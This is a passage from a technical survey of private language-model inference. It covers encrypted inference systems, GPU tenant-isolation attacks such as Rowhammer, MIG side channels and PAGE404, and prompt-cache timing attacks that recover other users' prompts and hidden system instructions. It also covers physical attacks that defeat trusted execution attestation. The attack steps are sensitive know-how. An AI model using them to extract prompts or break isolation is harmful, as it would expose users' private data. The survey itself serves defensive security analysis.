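Most earlier systems classified a text or produced a single next token. They had no way to keep an encrypted KV cache, so to write a reply they had to process the whole text again for every new token. Packing many numbers into each ciphertext made this worse. One CKKS ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers. A long prompt fills many ciphertexts, but a single new token in Llama 3 has only 4,096 numbers, so the server computes on a full ciphertext and uses an eighth of it.

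*Cachemir* fills the empty space with copies of the token's numbers, arranged so that one operation does several parts of the matrix product at once. It also stores the encrypted keys and values in a layout that lets the server append new ones with almost no extra computation. With GPU acceleration, Llama-3-8B took under 100 seconds per output token. If the time grew in proportion to model size, as Das and colleagues assume for NEXUS, a 70-billion-parameter model would need up to about 15 minutes per token. That is much faster than the 4 hours they project for a single NEXUS query, but still far too slow for a conversation.

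*Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a hybrid called CryptoGen. For inputs of 128 to 512 tokens, CryptoGen was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster per token than earlier systems without a cache.

Three other results from 2026 give concrete running times:

| System | Model and input | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 are encrypted | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s to read the prompt, then 33 s per output token |
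| Themis (Fan and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s to read the prompt |
| FESC | 12-layer Mamba model, 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 77 min for the document |

At 33 seconds per token, a 100-token reply would take 55 minutes. Park and colleagues can accept a long prompt because the server reads most of it in plaintext. This suits a user who attaches a public document and asks a private question about it, but not one who attaches a medical record. Das and colleagues cite a later version of the work that scales to Llama-3-8B.

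Themis encrypts the whole prompt, and its 366 seconds exclude the time the user takes to encrypt it. Fan and colleagues report that replacing the non-linear functions with polynomials raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, only from 12.67 to 12.79. But they measured this on unencrypted data, and their paper has a placeholder where the figure for encrypted data should be. Their evidence for the encrypted version is that it chose the expected next token in three runs of one test.

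Doubling the length of a text also quadruples the work of computing encrypted attention. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing the transformer with Mamba, a type of model that updates a running summary as it processes text. However, this means a company can't use the transformer it already has.

### Shuffling or dividing plaintext instead

Some designers avoid most of this overhead by letting servers compute on disguised plaintext. STIP (2023) shuffles the numbers the server works on, and Cascade (2025) divides a prompt's tokens among several servers. Neither needs an enclave. Das and colleagues include both in their audit but separate them from the cryptographic systems, because their protection does not rely on a hard mathematical problem.

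*PermLLM* (2024) uses secret sharing for most of the work but reveals some intermediate values in shuffled order. It defends the shuffling by arguing that with at least 32 attention heads to rearrange, there are more than $32!$ possible orders, or about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$, too many for anyone to guess the right one.

An attacker may not need the order, though, because shuffling leaves the values unchanged. If the server has the model and sees the shuffled values 2.5, 0.3 and −1.2, it can compute the values each candidate token would produce, sort them, and look for a token that gives −1.2, 0.3 and 2.5. PermLLM concedes that an attacker with enormous computing power could test every possible input this way.

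The search can be much smaller when the shuffled values come from a model that reads from left to right, because an attacker can guess one token at a time. Luo and colleagues recovered text from a KV cache this way, and the same approach works here in principle. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most 2.6 million guesses, compared with $128{,}000^{20}$ for testing every complete prompt.

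PermLLM avoids this attack by revealing the shuffled values only to the user, who already knows the prompt. But a user who sees enough intermediate values may be able to recover the weights that produced them. Das and colleagues cite a 2026 attack that recovered weights despite shuffling, and another that reconstructed users' inputs from a model split between two parties. They do not say whether either attack targeted STIP or Cascade.

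*CENTAUR* (2024) tests how much private data leaks when a permutation scheme leaves some intermediate results in plaintext. One attack recovered more than 90.3% of the data from these results. CENTAUR shuffles them too, and the attacks then did much worse. But the attackers treated the shuffled numbers as if they were in the right order, so the tests are weak evidence of protection against an attacker who sorts the numbers first.

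Splitting a model across several machines doesn't hide the prompt if each machine receives complete intermediate results. In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks (2025)*, an attacker reconstructed most of a Wikipedia paragraph from the values entering the model's 37th layer. Cascade gives each server only some of the tokens, which should make reconstruction harder. Like multi-party computation, it assumes the servers don't collude, but it has no proof that one server's portion reveals nothing.

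### What the server still learns

Even though FESC protects both the input and the weights, the server can still see the length of the text, the size and timing of messages, and whether the run stopped early. As with GIFT, the server can also count the tokens in a reply. The user could hide the length by padding every prompt and reply to a standard size, but at 33 to 100 seconds per token, padding would add a lot of time.

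Unprotected weights are a bigger problem for a company that rents its GPUs. In homomorphic systems and in most hybrids, the server holds the weights in plaintext, and "protecting the model" means hiding it from the user. If the server belongs to a cloud provider, the provider can copy the model. Themis does not try to protect the weights at all. Multi-party computation can split the weights into shares as well, so that no single provider has them, but the matrix products then take more work, and the company has to rent from at least two providers that it trusts not to collude.

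Most of these systems also assume that the server runs the agreed computation. A dishonest provider could save money by running a smaller model on the ciphertext, and the user would get a worse answer without knowing why. Attestation on a confidential GPU addresses this, but a homomorphic system needs a separate proof of correct computation, which Themis, FESC and CryptoGen do not include.

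## Can tenants who share a GPU spy on each other?

Under homomorphic encryption, another tenant could read all of the GPU's memory and see the prompt only as ciphertext. Software isolation and confidential mode both leave the prompt in plaintext on the chip. Honeycomb, Guardian and NVIDIA's MIG partitions let tenants share a GPU and are designed to isolate them from each other, while confidential mode currently gives the whole GPU to one virtual machine.

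Researchers have broken the separation between tenants by reading or corrupting memory and by timing shared hardware. They have also learned about other people's prompts just from the ordinary behaviour of a language model service.

### Reading and corrupting a neighbour's memory

The simplest leak comes from uncleared memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that one program could recover another's language model replies from data left in the GPU's local memory, the small, fast memory shared by a group of threads. The flaw affected some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs but not NVIDIA's.

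Tenants can also attack the software around the GPU. Many clouds separate customers with containers, which share one host operating system. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container could use the flaw to take over the host, which on an ordinary GPU server would expose every other tenant on the machine. Confidential virtual machines are designed to withstand a hostile host, so they would still protect the prompts and weights.

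Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness in memory chips. These chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and rapidly activating one row many times drains charge from neighbouring rows until some bits flip. An attacker can therefore corrupt a victim's data without accessing the row that holds it. Memory chips have a defence that refreshes the neighbours of frequently activated rows, but attackers evade it by hiding the rows they are hammering among decoys.

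*GPUHammer* (2025) produced the first such bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU, an A6000 workstation card, and used them to make machine learning models less accurate. *GPUBreach* (2026) corrupted the GPU's page tables, which record the physical memory behind each program's addresses. Flipping a bit there can make an attacker's address point to another user's data. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026), the attack let one user steal another's cryptographic keys while the keys were briefly in GPU memory.

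NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ECC probably keeps one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit in those 16 bytes and detect two, but three may cause it to make a wrong repair. That was enough while flips were rare. GPUHammer had found only about 16 per gigabyte, because it activated decoy rows as often as the rows that cause the flips.

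GPUThor activates the damaging rows about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. It caused 114,488 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000 with ECC off, and 377,552 on an A5000. Across four GPU models, Lin and colleagues found 387 places where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes and two where three bits did.

Lin and colleagues then turned ECC on in the A6000. About once an hour, an error occurred that ECC could not repair, and the GPU was unusable until it was reset, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. The GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting such an error. In that time the attacker's kernel could use the corrupted data, and they gained administrator rights with ECC on. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a notice to research computing centres, reports that NVIDIA updated its advice in response.

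These attacks all target GDDR6, the separate memory chips on workstation and gaming cards. The H100 and B200 instead use stacked memory inside the chip package. GPUHammer found no bit flips in the stacked memory of an A100, and GPUBreach left MIG and virtual GPUs out of scope because nobody had shown Rowhammer on such server GPUs. This is only mildly reassuring, because GPUHammer's pattern also found no flips on an RTX 3080 with GDDR6, and Lin and colleagues did not try their stronger pattern on stacked memory.

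### From a GPU bug to the server process

Two users of the same service can share a GPU even when one company rents the whole GPU. In *GHost in the Shell*, Roh, Choi and colleagues study a Linux feature that lets a GPU kernel read and write the ordinary CPU memory of the program that launched it. Recent NVIDIA drivers turn this feature on by default, so a program can be exposed even if its developers never intended to use it.

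Their attack on an inference service built with PyTorch works as follows:

1. A customer sends an input that triggers a memory bug in one of the service's GPU kernels and makes the kernel run the customer's code.
2. That code looks up where the server program keeps its data in CPU memory. Programs randomise these locations to frustrate attackers, but NVIDIA's CUDA library leaves a pointer at a fixed address that leads to a list of them.
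3. The code overwrites a return address, which tells the CPU where to continue after finishing a function.
4. The CPU jumps to an address that the attacker chose.

An attacker who controlled the server process could read other customers' prompts as well as the model. Roh and colleagues confirmed that they could redirect the CPU, but they assumed that PyTorch would contain a suitable bug. That is reasonable for software of this size, though an attacker would still have to find the bug.

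Their defence, SHELL, changes the compiler and NVIDIA's driver so that a kernel can reach only the CPU memory that the program deliberately passed to it. They report negligible overhead. Confidential mode should also block the attack, because the GPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory.

### Which defences stop direct attacks

Honeycomb's validator and Guardian's fence stop a kernel from addressing a neighbour's memory, and Honeycomb also rejects kernels that read registers they have not set. Neither would obviously stop Rowhammer, because a hammering kernel reads only memory it is allowed to read. Honeycomb assumes that nobody can alter the GPU's memory, but Rowhammer alters it. The published Rowhammer attacks used NVIDIA cards, so nobody has shown that they work on the AMD card used to test Honeycomb.

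GIFT lets customers send text but not kernels, so a customer could not run code to hammer the GPU's memory. But a bug in an approved kernel could still give an attacker the foothold that Roh and colleagues describe. In plain GIFT, the monitor launches the kernels and holds every user's key, which makes it an attractive target. GIFT-CC uses confidential mode and should not have this weakness.

Giving each company its own GPU removes neighbours who could read its memory or corrupt it with Rowhammer. It does not protect against customers who use the same server. Lin and colleagues point out that an unprivileged program on a single-tenant machine could still use Rowhammer to gain administrator rights. So a company that runs other people's code on its own GPU remains at risk.

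### Timing what MIG does not divide

Because MIG divides the cores, cache and memory, it blocks most of the older attacks, in which tenants competed for the same cache. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) found that all partitions still shared the last-level TLB, a small store of recent address translations.

Researchers built a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to pass data across a boundary meant to isolate them. This could matter if, for example, a company unknowingly installed a malicious library that sent data to an attacker's program in another partition. The sender fills the shared TLB to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0, and the receiver detects the difference because its own address translations slow down when the TLB is full. On a commercial cloud, the channel carried up to 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% accuracy.

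A side channel is harder to build because the victim isn't cooperating. Zhang, Allen and colleagues could tell which of six machine learning frameworks was running in another partition. But in *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) note that the TLB attack works only while a model is loading. They report that, according to NVIDIA, Hopper GPUs no longer have this leak.

*Behind Bars* describes a different leak on the H100. Launching a kernel triggers a memory barrier, an operation that makes earlier reads and writes finish before later ones begin. A barrier in one partition slows a particular type of memory read in the others by only about 0.7%, but the timings are steady enough for a spy to detect when a neighbour launches kernels.

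Language models launch kernels in recognisable patterns. A model runs long kernels far apart while it reads a prompt, and short ones in quick succession while it writes a reply. A classifier trained on recordings of these patterns identified which of 20 models another tenant was running about 94% of the time. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, the duration of the writing phase revealed the exact length of replies of 30 to 100 tokens in 97.4% of cases.

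This precision depends on the victim answering one prompt at a time. If the server batches several, a spy can see that some replies ended earlier than others but can't reliably match lengths to prompts. Gu, Levine and colleagues argue that customers who rent a partition usually have light traffic, so batches of one are common. Other tenants also add noise. When two more partitions were launching kernels, the capacity of the researchers' covert channel fell from 1.57 kilobits per second to between 0.77 and 0.93.

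### PAGE404: watching pages move

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack on the GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to an Arm-based NVIDIA CPU by a fast link. The GPU can read CPU memory directly, and hardware counters track which regions it reads most. After 256 reads, the driver moves the page into the GPU's own memory. The partitions share the counters and the driver, and the attack exploits both.

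The spy can use the counters without seeing any of the victim's data:

1. The spy reads one of its own pages in CPU memory 254 times.
2. It waits while the victim's program runs in another partition. There are only enough counters for a few hundred pages, so if the victim reads many pages in CPU memory, the GPU may reuse the spy's counter and lose its count.
3. The spy reads its page twice more. If the page moves to GPU memory, the counter survived. If it stays where it was, the victim was probably active.

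Two cooperating programs could send about 8,500 bits per second this way with a 1.5% error rate, or 15,500 with an error rate of about 5% if they used two groups of counters. At the slower rate, a malicious program could send about a thousand characters of text per second, but sending the 16 GB of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model would take almost six months.

The second channel works because the driver delays the spy's page moves when it is busy with a neighbour's kernel launches or memory requests. The channel carried about 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but only about half the attempts succeeded. It is more useful for spying, because a victim's program causes a pattern of delays even if it never reads CPU memory from the GPU.

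Nazaraliyev and colleagues used recordings of about 48 seconds to identify, with up to 94% accuracy, which of 20 language models the victim was running. They did equally well with 25 other GPU programs. They also recognised ordinary CPU programs with about 89% accuracy, so a tenant could reveal what it was doing even without using the GPU.

The spy has to record the candidate models in advance. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained the classifier on one cloud's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. That classifier used delays measured while the model loads, so a service that loads its model once and runs for weeks would give a spy few chances to record them.

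The evidence for estimating prompt length is more limited. The spy estimated the combined length of the prompt and reply, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answering 20 prompts one at a time, and the test recordings appear to come from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings. The spy found the end of each reply from the pattern left when the program shut down, but a real server would keep running.

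The model was also slow, taking 39 seconds to write 128 tokens. At that speed, an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to a timing error of about 1.4 seconds. If the timing error stayed the same on a server that writes 50 tokens per second, the estimate would be off by about 70 tokens.

| Study | GPU | What the partitions shared | Fastest reported covert channel | What a spy could identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
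| Zhang, Allen and colleagues | A commercial cloud's MIG partitions | Last-level TLB | About 31 kilobits per second | The machine learning framework, from six |
| Gu, Levine and colleagues | H100 | Side effects of memory barriers | 1.57 kilobits per second | The model, from 20, and the reply length |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200 | Page counters and the driver | 15.5 kilobits per second | The model, from 20, and the approximate length of prompt and reply |

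NVIDIA acknowledged the PAGE404 findings but does not consider them a security issue, replying that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink, because the tenants compete for the counters and the driver. They add that on machines with several GH200s, tenants could affect each other through the driver even without sharing a physical link.

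NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, since none of the three studies recovered any words of a prompt or any model weights. But the name of a specialised medical or legal model can reveal a good deal about the customer who runs it. Nazaraliyev and colleagues think finer attacks are possible. One counter covers 2 MB of memory but the driver allocates 64 KB pages, so a spy whose page is next to a victim's could estimate, to within 5%, how often the victim read its own page. They have not used this to steal a secret. The findings contradict NVIDIA's advertising of MIG as complete isolation, and the answer about NVLink does not address the problem.

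### The price of a whole GPU

Honeycomb, Guardian and GIFT all exclude side channels from their scope, so they offer no guarantee against these leaks. Other ways of sharing a GPU also have side channels. Jin, Guo and Zhang used the TLB to attack across virtual machines that share a virtual GPU. *Veiled Pathways* reports channels between MIG partitions through hardware outside the cores, including one based on changes in the GPU's clock frequency.

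Hardware fixes have closed individual leaks. Gu, Levine and colleagues report that, according to NVIDIA, stronger isolation on Blackwell weakens the signal they used. Tenants can also disguise their own activity, for example by renting a second partition that issues random barriers, or by merging many small kernels into a few long ones. Merging kernels would also reduce launch delays in confidential mode, but closed libraries make it hard. To fix PAGE404, NVIDIA would need to give each partition its own counters and separate the partitions' use of the driver. Since each new study has found another shared part, a customer who needs to hide even which model it runs has good reason to avoid sharing a GPU.

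Such a customer would pay for up to seven times as much hardware by renting a whole GPU instead of the smallest MIG partition. The multiple is lower for models that don't fit in that partition. Seven partitions of an 80 GB H100 would have at most about 11 GB each, too little for an 8-billion-parameter model at the usual two bytes per parameter. A customer who needs half the GPU would pay for twice the hardware they need, and one whose model fills the GPU would pay nothing extra.

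Tenants on separate GPUs can still spy on each other if they share the links between those GPUs, such as NVLink. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and Nazaraliyev (2025) found that NVLink activity was visible from another virtual machine on Google Cloud. They could recognise which 3D character a victim was rendering, scoring above 88% on a measure that accounts for both missed and false identifications. A customer can avoid this by renting every GPU in the server, which makes sense for a very large model but not for a small one.

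Leaks between MIG partitions will matter more if NVIDIA lets tenants with confidential virtual machines share a GPU through MIG, because customers would then rely on the partitions to separate enclaves. Gu, Levine and colleagues could not test MIG with confidential virtual machines because NVIDIA had not released a driver for it.

### Prompt caches that reveal what others asked

A customer can learn about another customer's prompt just by having an account and timing the service's replies. A reply starts sooner when the service reuses a saved KV cache. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot, "Explain my test results for hepatitis C". An attacker who sends the same opening words and gets an unusually fast first token learns that somebody has recently asked something similar. If the reply is slow, the attacker can try "hepatitis B".

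*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) turned this into a search that recovers a prompt one token at a time. The search could uncover other users' requests and the hidden instructions that a company places before each conversation. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used timing tests on commercial services and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches across all their users. The tests also revealed the type of model behind one of OpenAI's products, which had not been public. Providers may have changed their policies since.

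The attack is easier in some settings than in others. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the signal's strength depends on the length of the shared opening, model size, server load and hardware. A short match on a busy server may save too little time to notice. The attacker also needs good guesses, which language models can supply. In the same study, a model could recover hidden information in up to 52.5% of the prompts that contained secrets.

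The defence is to give each user a separate cache. GIFT already does this, because every block of the KV cache belongs to one user. Confidential mode doesn't, since it runs the same serving software with the same cache, but it lets a customer check by attestation that the approved software keeps caches apart. *CacheProbe* (2026) audits gateways, services that pass on requests to model providers. If a gateway sends all its customers' requests through one account, those customers would still share one cache at a provider that separates caches by account.

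Giving each user a separate cache takes more memory and computation. For every token, OPT-13B caches a key and a value of 5,120 numbers each in all 40 of its layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 800 KB, so a company's standard instructions of 1,000 tokens take up 800 MB. Fifty users with their own copies would need 40 GB, half the memory of an H100, instead of 800 MB for one shared copy. The server would also have to process the same instructions fifty times. Giving each company its own GPU doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can be another customer of that company, and a GPU for each user would cost far more than separate caches.

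### Lengths that encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its size. If a service sends each token as soon as the model produces it, someone watching the network can see message sizes that vary with the number of characters in each token. A reply that begins "The patient" might produce one message of three characters and another of eight, counting the space. The sizes alone don't identify the words, but they narrow the possibilities, and a whole reply provides many sizes to work from. The observer doesn't need to rent the GPU or run any software on the server.

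Even without individual message sizes, an observer can learn something about the task from the total lengths of the prompt and reply. A long prompt with a short reply suggests a summary, while a short prompt with a long reply suggests a request to write something. GIFT and homomorphic encryption leave these lengths visible to the server, and a confidential GPU doesn't change the size of what the service sends over the network.

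A service can pad every message to the same size, which hides the length of each token but not the number of tokens. Sending tokens in fixed groups at regular intervals hides more but makes the reply appear less smoothly. To hide the number of tokens, the service has to pad the whole reply. If it always sent enough dummy messages to reach 1,000 tokens, a 100-token answer would use ten times the bandwidth. The GPU could skip generating the dummy tokens, but then a neighbour who could time its kernels would still learn the real length.

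## Can the machine's operator defeat trusted hardware?

A company that rents every GPU in a server faces no risk from other tenants, but the cloud operator still has physical access to the server. Advocates of secure computation say that a TEE only moves trust to the chip maker and whoever guards the server. This objection also applies to confidential GPUs, because each one works as an extension of a confidential virtual machine on a CPU.

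### Listening to the memory bus

Most of a confidential virtual machine's data is stored in memory modules plugged into the motherboard. The CPU encrypts the data before sending it there, but on Intel's and AMD's current server processors, the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose one address holds a test result, either "positive" or "negative", and someone watching the memory bus sees ciphertext A, then B, then A again. They know that the result changed and changed back. If they ever learn what A stands for, they can recognise that result whenever it reappears there under the same key.

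Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for watching the bus at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. Their device, called an interposer, sits between a memory module and its slot. Researchers disclosed three such attacks in 2025:

| Attack | Equipment | Memory | Affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP through a similar attack | Reading and writing protected memory |
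| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Theft of the key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Intel SGX, Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Theft of that key on Intel, and of keys inside a virtual machine on AMD |

The price given for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, one of the two universities that developed the attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* credits several of the Battering RAM researchers with an attack on SEV-SNP that could compromise the secrecy and integrity of a virtual machine. In the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual gives a time of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail.

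All three attacks require access to the motherboard, and Chuang and colleagues also modified the operating system. A remote hacker can rarely do both, but the server's operator can.

### What a forged CPU report does to the GPU

Chuang and colleagues could use a key taken from an Intel processor to sign an attestation report for any software on any computer. Intel's system rated the machines they took the key from "UpToDate", its highest level of trust, so a customer who checked the rating would have seen nothing wrong.

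Chuang and colleagues forged the virtual machine's report and borrowed the GPU's report from a genuine GPU in a different computer. Both passed, although the workload ran with no protection. They demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, Phala's software for running containers under TDX. One was a chat interface for a language model.

In this attack, the checks did not establish that the GPU and the CPU were in the same machine. A model owner's key server that relied on those checks would have sent the key for the weights to an unprotected computer, and users would have sent their prompts there. NVIDIA's chip itself did not fail, since nobody extracted a GPU's key or broke through its firewalls.

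On AMD's newest processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, which is different from forging the machine's attestation report. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's attestation keys are in main memory, where an interposer can access them. AMD's processors also had a feature that hides ciphertext from a hostile hypervisor, but it does not hide data on the bus. Observing ciphertext can also reveal model weights. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted weights this way.

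### What the makers promise and what users hear

Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that such attacks fall outside what its memory encryption protects, as it had stated in 2021, so it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position but acknowledges that the newer attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fixes either, for the same reason.

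NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs send unencrypted traffic to one another over NVLink. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asks whether a physical attack could compromise that traffic. The reply confirms that it could, but adds that an attacker may struggle to obtain equipment that decodes the proprietary link. That may be true today, but people made similar arguments about the memory bus until Chuang and colleagues built their device for under $1,000.

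*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that one company usually owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor. The makers' threat model trusts that company to guard the machine but not to run the software on it, a distinction most customers would not expect.

Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, writes that all three makers promise to keep data secret even if an attacker has fully compromised the server's operating system. TEE.fail is consistent with that claim, which concerns software, but it contradicts NVIDIA's broader promise that nobody at all can look at users' data, at least where the operator is willing to open the server's case. Apple's more cautious statement that it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone fits the evidence better.

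The makers' threat model makes sense for a large cloud. The Ritual engineer describes guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres, where an attacker would have to fit an interposer, run it and remove it without anyone reporting it. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze calls it a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary, and thinks the purpose of confidential computing is to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. By that standard, TEEs are still useful. They give much less protection to a customer who rents from a small, unknown operator or from a network that lets anyone add a machine.

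### Can new hardware stop this?

Some newer Intel processors have an integrity mode, which stores a short code with each piece of data and checks that code when the data is read. Intel says this gives additional protection against attacks such as Battering RAM, which interferes with memory addresses. TEE.fail reads data without altering it, so the code cannot detect the attack. In an April technical paper, Intel (2026) still rates secrecy against physical attackers as "partial", with or without the integrity mode. Neither setting stops a physical attacker from replaying old data by putting back an earlier, once-valid ciphertext.

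A lasting fix would produce a different ciphertext each time the processor writes the same value. Intel's older SGX for desktop computers did this, but it protected at most 512 MB of memory, and servers needed up to 1 TB. According to Sakurai, Intel has discontinued the desktop version, partly because it was slow. Sakurai considers it unrealistic in 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in existing chips. Programmers can mix fresh random numbers into sensitive data before each write, but this takes extra memory and requires rewriting the serving software.

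### Attacks that need no access to the motherboard

A hostile operator can also attack through software, which leaves less physical evidence. With TDXRay, the host can trace which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. A single trace of the tokenizer was enough to recover users' prompts, because the tokenizer looks up pieces of text in a table and the places it reads depend on the words.

AMD's *TDXRay* classifies these techniques as already known and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP. It advises developers to follow existing practices such as constant-time code, whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. That advice suits cryptographic code better than a tokenizer built around table lookups. Tokenizing on the user's device, as GIFT does, would remove this leak.

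Other attacks break protections that AMD does promise. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, in which malicious start-up firmware leaves memory routing open to change after SEV-SNP is active. The host could then read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation report. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it.

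A post by a Ritual engineer points to a weakness in the hardware descriptions that a host gives a virtual machine at start-up. These descriptions contain small programs that the guest operating system runs with access to its private memory. Edgeless Systems reproduced an attack on SEV-SNP that uses such programs. According to the post, attestation on Google Cloud does not verify the descriptions, so a customer could check the start-up firmware and still miss a back door.

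### Patches, revocation and the makers' own keys

Hardware makers can often patch firmware flaws. In December 2025 AMD began releasing updates for a flaw that could let an attacker run code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* states that the attack requires physical access and is outside the threat model, so AMD sometimes fixes problems it has not promised to prevent. But a patch protects a customer only if the verifier rejects machines without it, because a hostile operator has an incentive to keep running the old version.

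A stolen key must be revoked, which means telling verifiers to stop accepting it. Sakurai notes that somebody must first report the theft to the chip maker, which may take time to act. TEE.fail makes this harder because a forged attestation report looks like a genuine one, so the theft may go unnoticed.

The customer also depends on whoever checks the report. On Azure, Microsoft's own service validates the hardware report and issues a token that customers can accept instead (Rezabek et al., 2026). A customer who relies on the token is trusting Microsoft to vouch for its own machine. Checking the hardware report directly helps less than it might, because on Azure the report measures a Microsoft software layer beneath the customer's operating system.

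The chip makers have even more power. Sakurai states that a maker knows the attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A maker that turned hostile, or that a court compelled, could therefore forge reports without touching a server. The Ritual engineer suggests that a government could combine such keys with the cloud provider's control of the network, but calls this part speculative. Apple requires two independent roots of trust for sensitive parts of its service, which defends against this because one maker's key is not enough.

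### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation report does not say where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an operator can therefore present a valid report from hardware in their own hands. Several schemes add a signed statement about who looks after the machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | The cloud provider, using a signing key that AMD certifies | SEV-SNP | Intended for cloud providers registered with AMD |
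| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner, or another party that signs for it | SGX, TDX | Its data format is still a draft |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA | A prototype, tested on CCA only in emulation |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security module | Confidential virtual machines | Adds another component to trust, and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds |
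| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that inspect machines | Machines in its registry | Requires inspections and a majority vote |

TEE Anchor describes a way for customers to check that a processor belongs to their cloud provider. Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the maker's certificate. The provider signs a list of certificates, one for each of its processors. If an attacker runs a customer's workload on processor 9137 at home and presents the provider's certificate for processor 5020, the numbers do not match and the customer's software refuses to connect. A signing key stolen from processor 9137 would not help, because the maker's certificate ties that key to the same number. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

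An insider with access to processor 5020 would still pass, and Sakurai leaves that case out of scope. The provider must also revoke the certificate when it sells or retires the machine, which matters more when certificates are long-lived. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) advise keeping certificates short-lived because verifiers may have no other way to limit the use of a stale one, but the default lifetime in Intel's tool is five years.

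Cloud providers differ in whether they prove that a processor is in their data centres. A Ritual engineer found that Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine runs in its cloud, but that Google signed nothing tying a TDX or SEV-SNP processor to its data centres. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own server and get a report that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix. It does sign certificates for its virtual security modules, but a customer also needs proof that the module and the processor belong together.

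### Limiting the damage from one bad machine

A service can make tampering less useful by hiding which server handles which user. If an operator has tampered with one server in a thousand and requests go to servers at random, a user who sends 50 requests has about a 5% chance of reaching a tampered server at least once, but the operator cannot target a particular journalist or patient. This works only if the system that assigns requests cannot identify the user, and a prompt containing the user's name still reveals who they are. A stolen key could let one attacker pose as many servers, but the fake servers' reports would all trace back to the same processor, so a public list of approved machines, such as Apple's ledger, should limit this attack.

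Publishing every version of the software, as Apple promises to do, keeps the operator from quietly giving one user a version that saves prompts. But a public log cannot stop someone who can forge an attestation report, since they can name an approved version while running something else. The log therefore needs to be combined with proof of location or a second root of trust.

### What cryptography asks for in return

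An interposer on a server that uses homomorphic encryption would record only ciphertext that the server's owner could already see. Defenders of secure computation are therefore right that physical access gives the operator no new way to read the prompt. However, their methods depend on other assumptions, and users cannot easily check all of them.

If the servers in multi-party computation pooled their shares, the user would see no sign of it. Attestation cannot show that two companies have not agreed to cooperate, and one court order may apply to both companies if they are in the same country. If the companies rent servers from the same cloud provider, that provider may have both shares in its memory.

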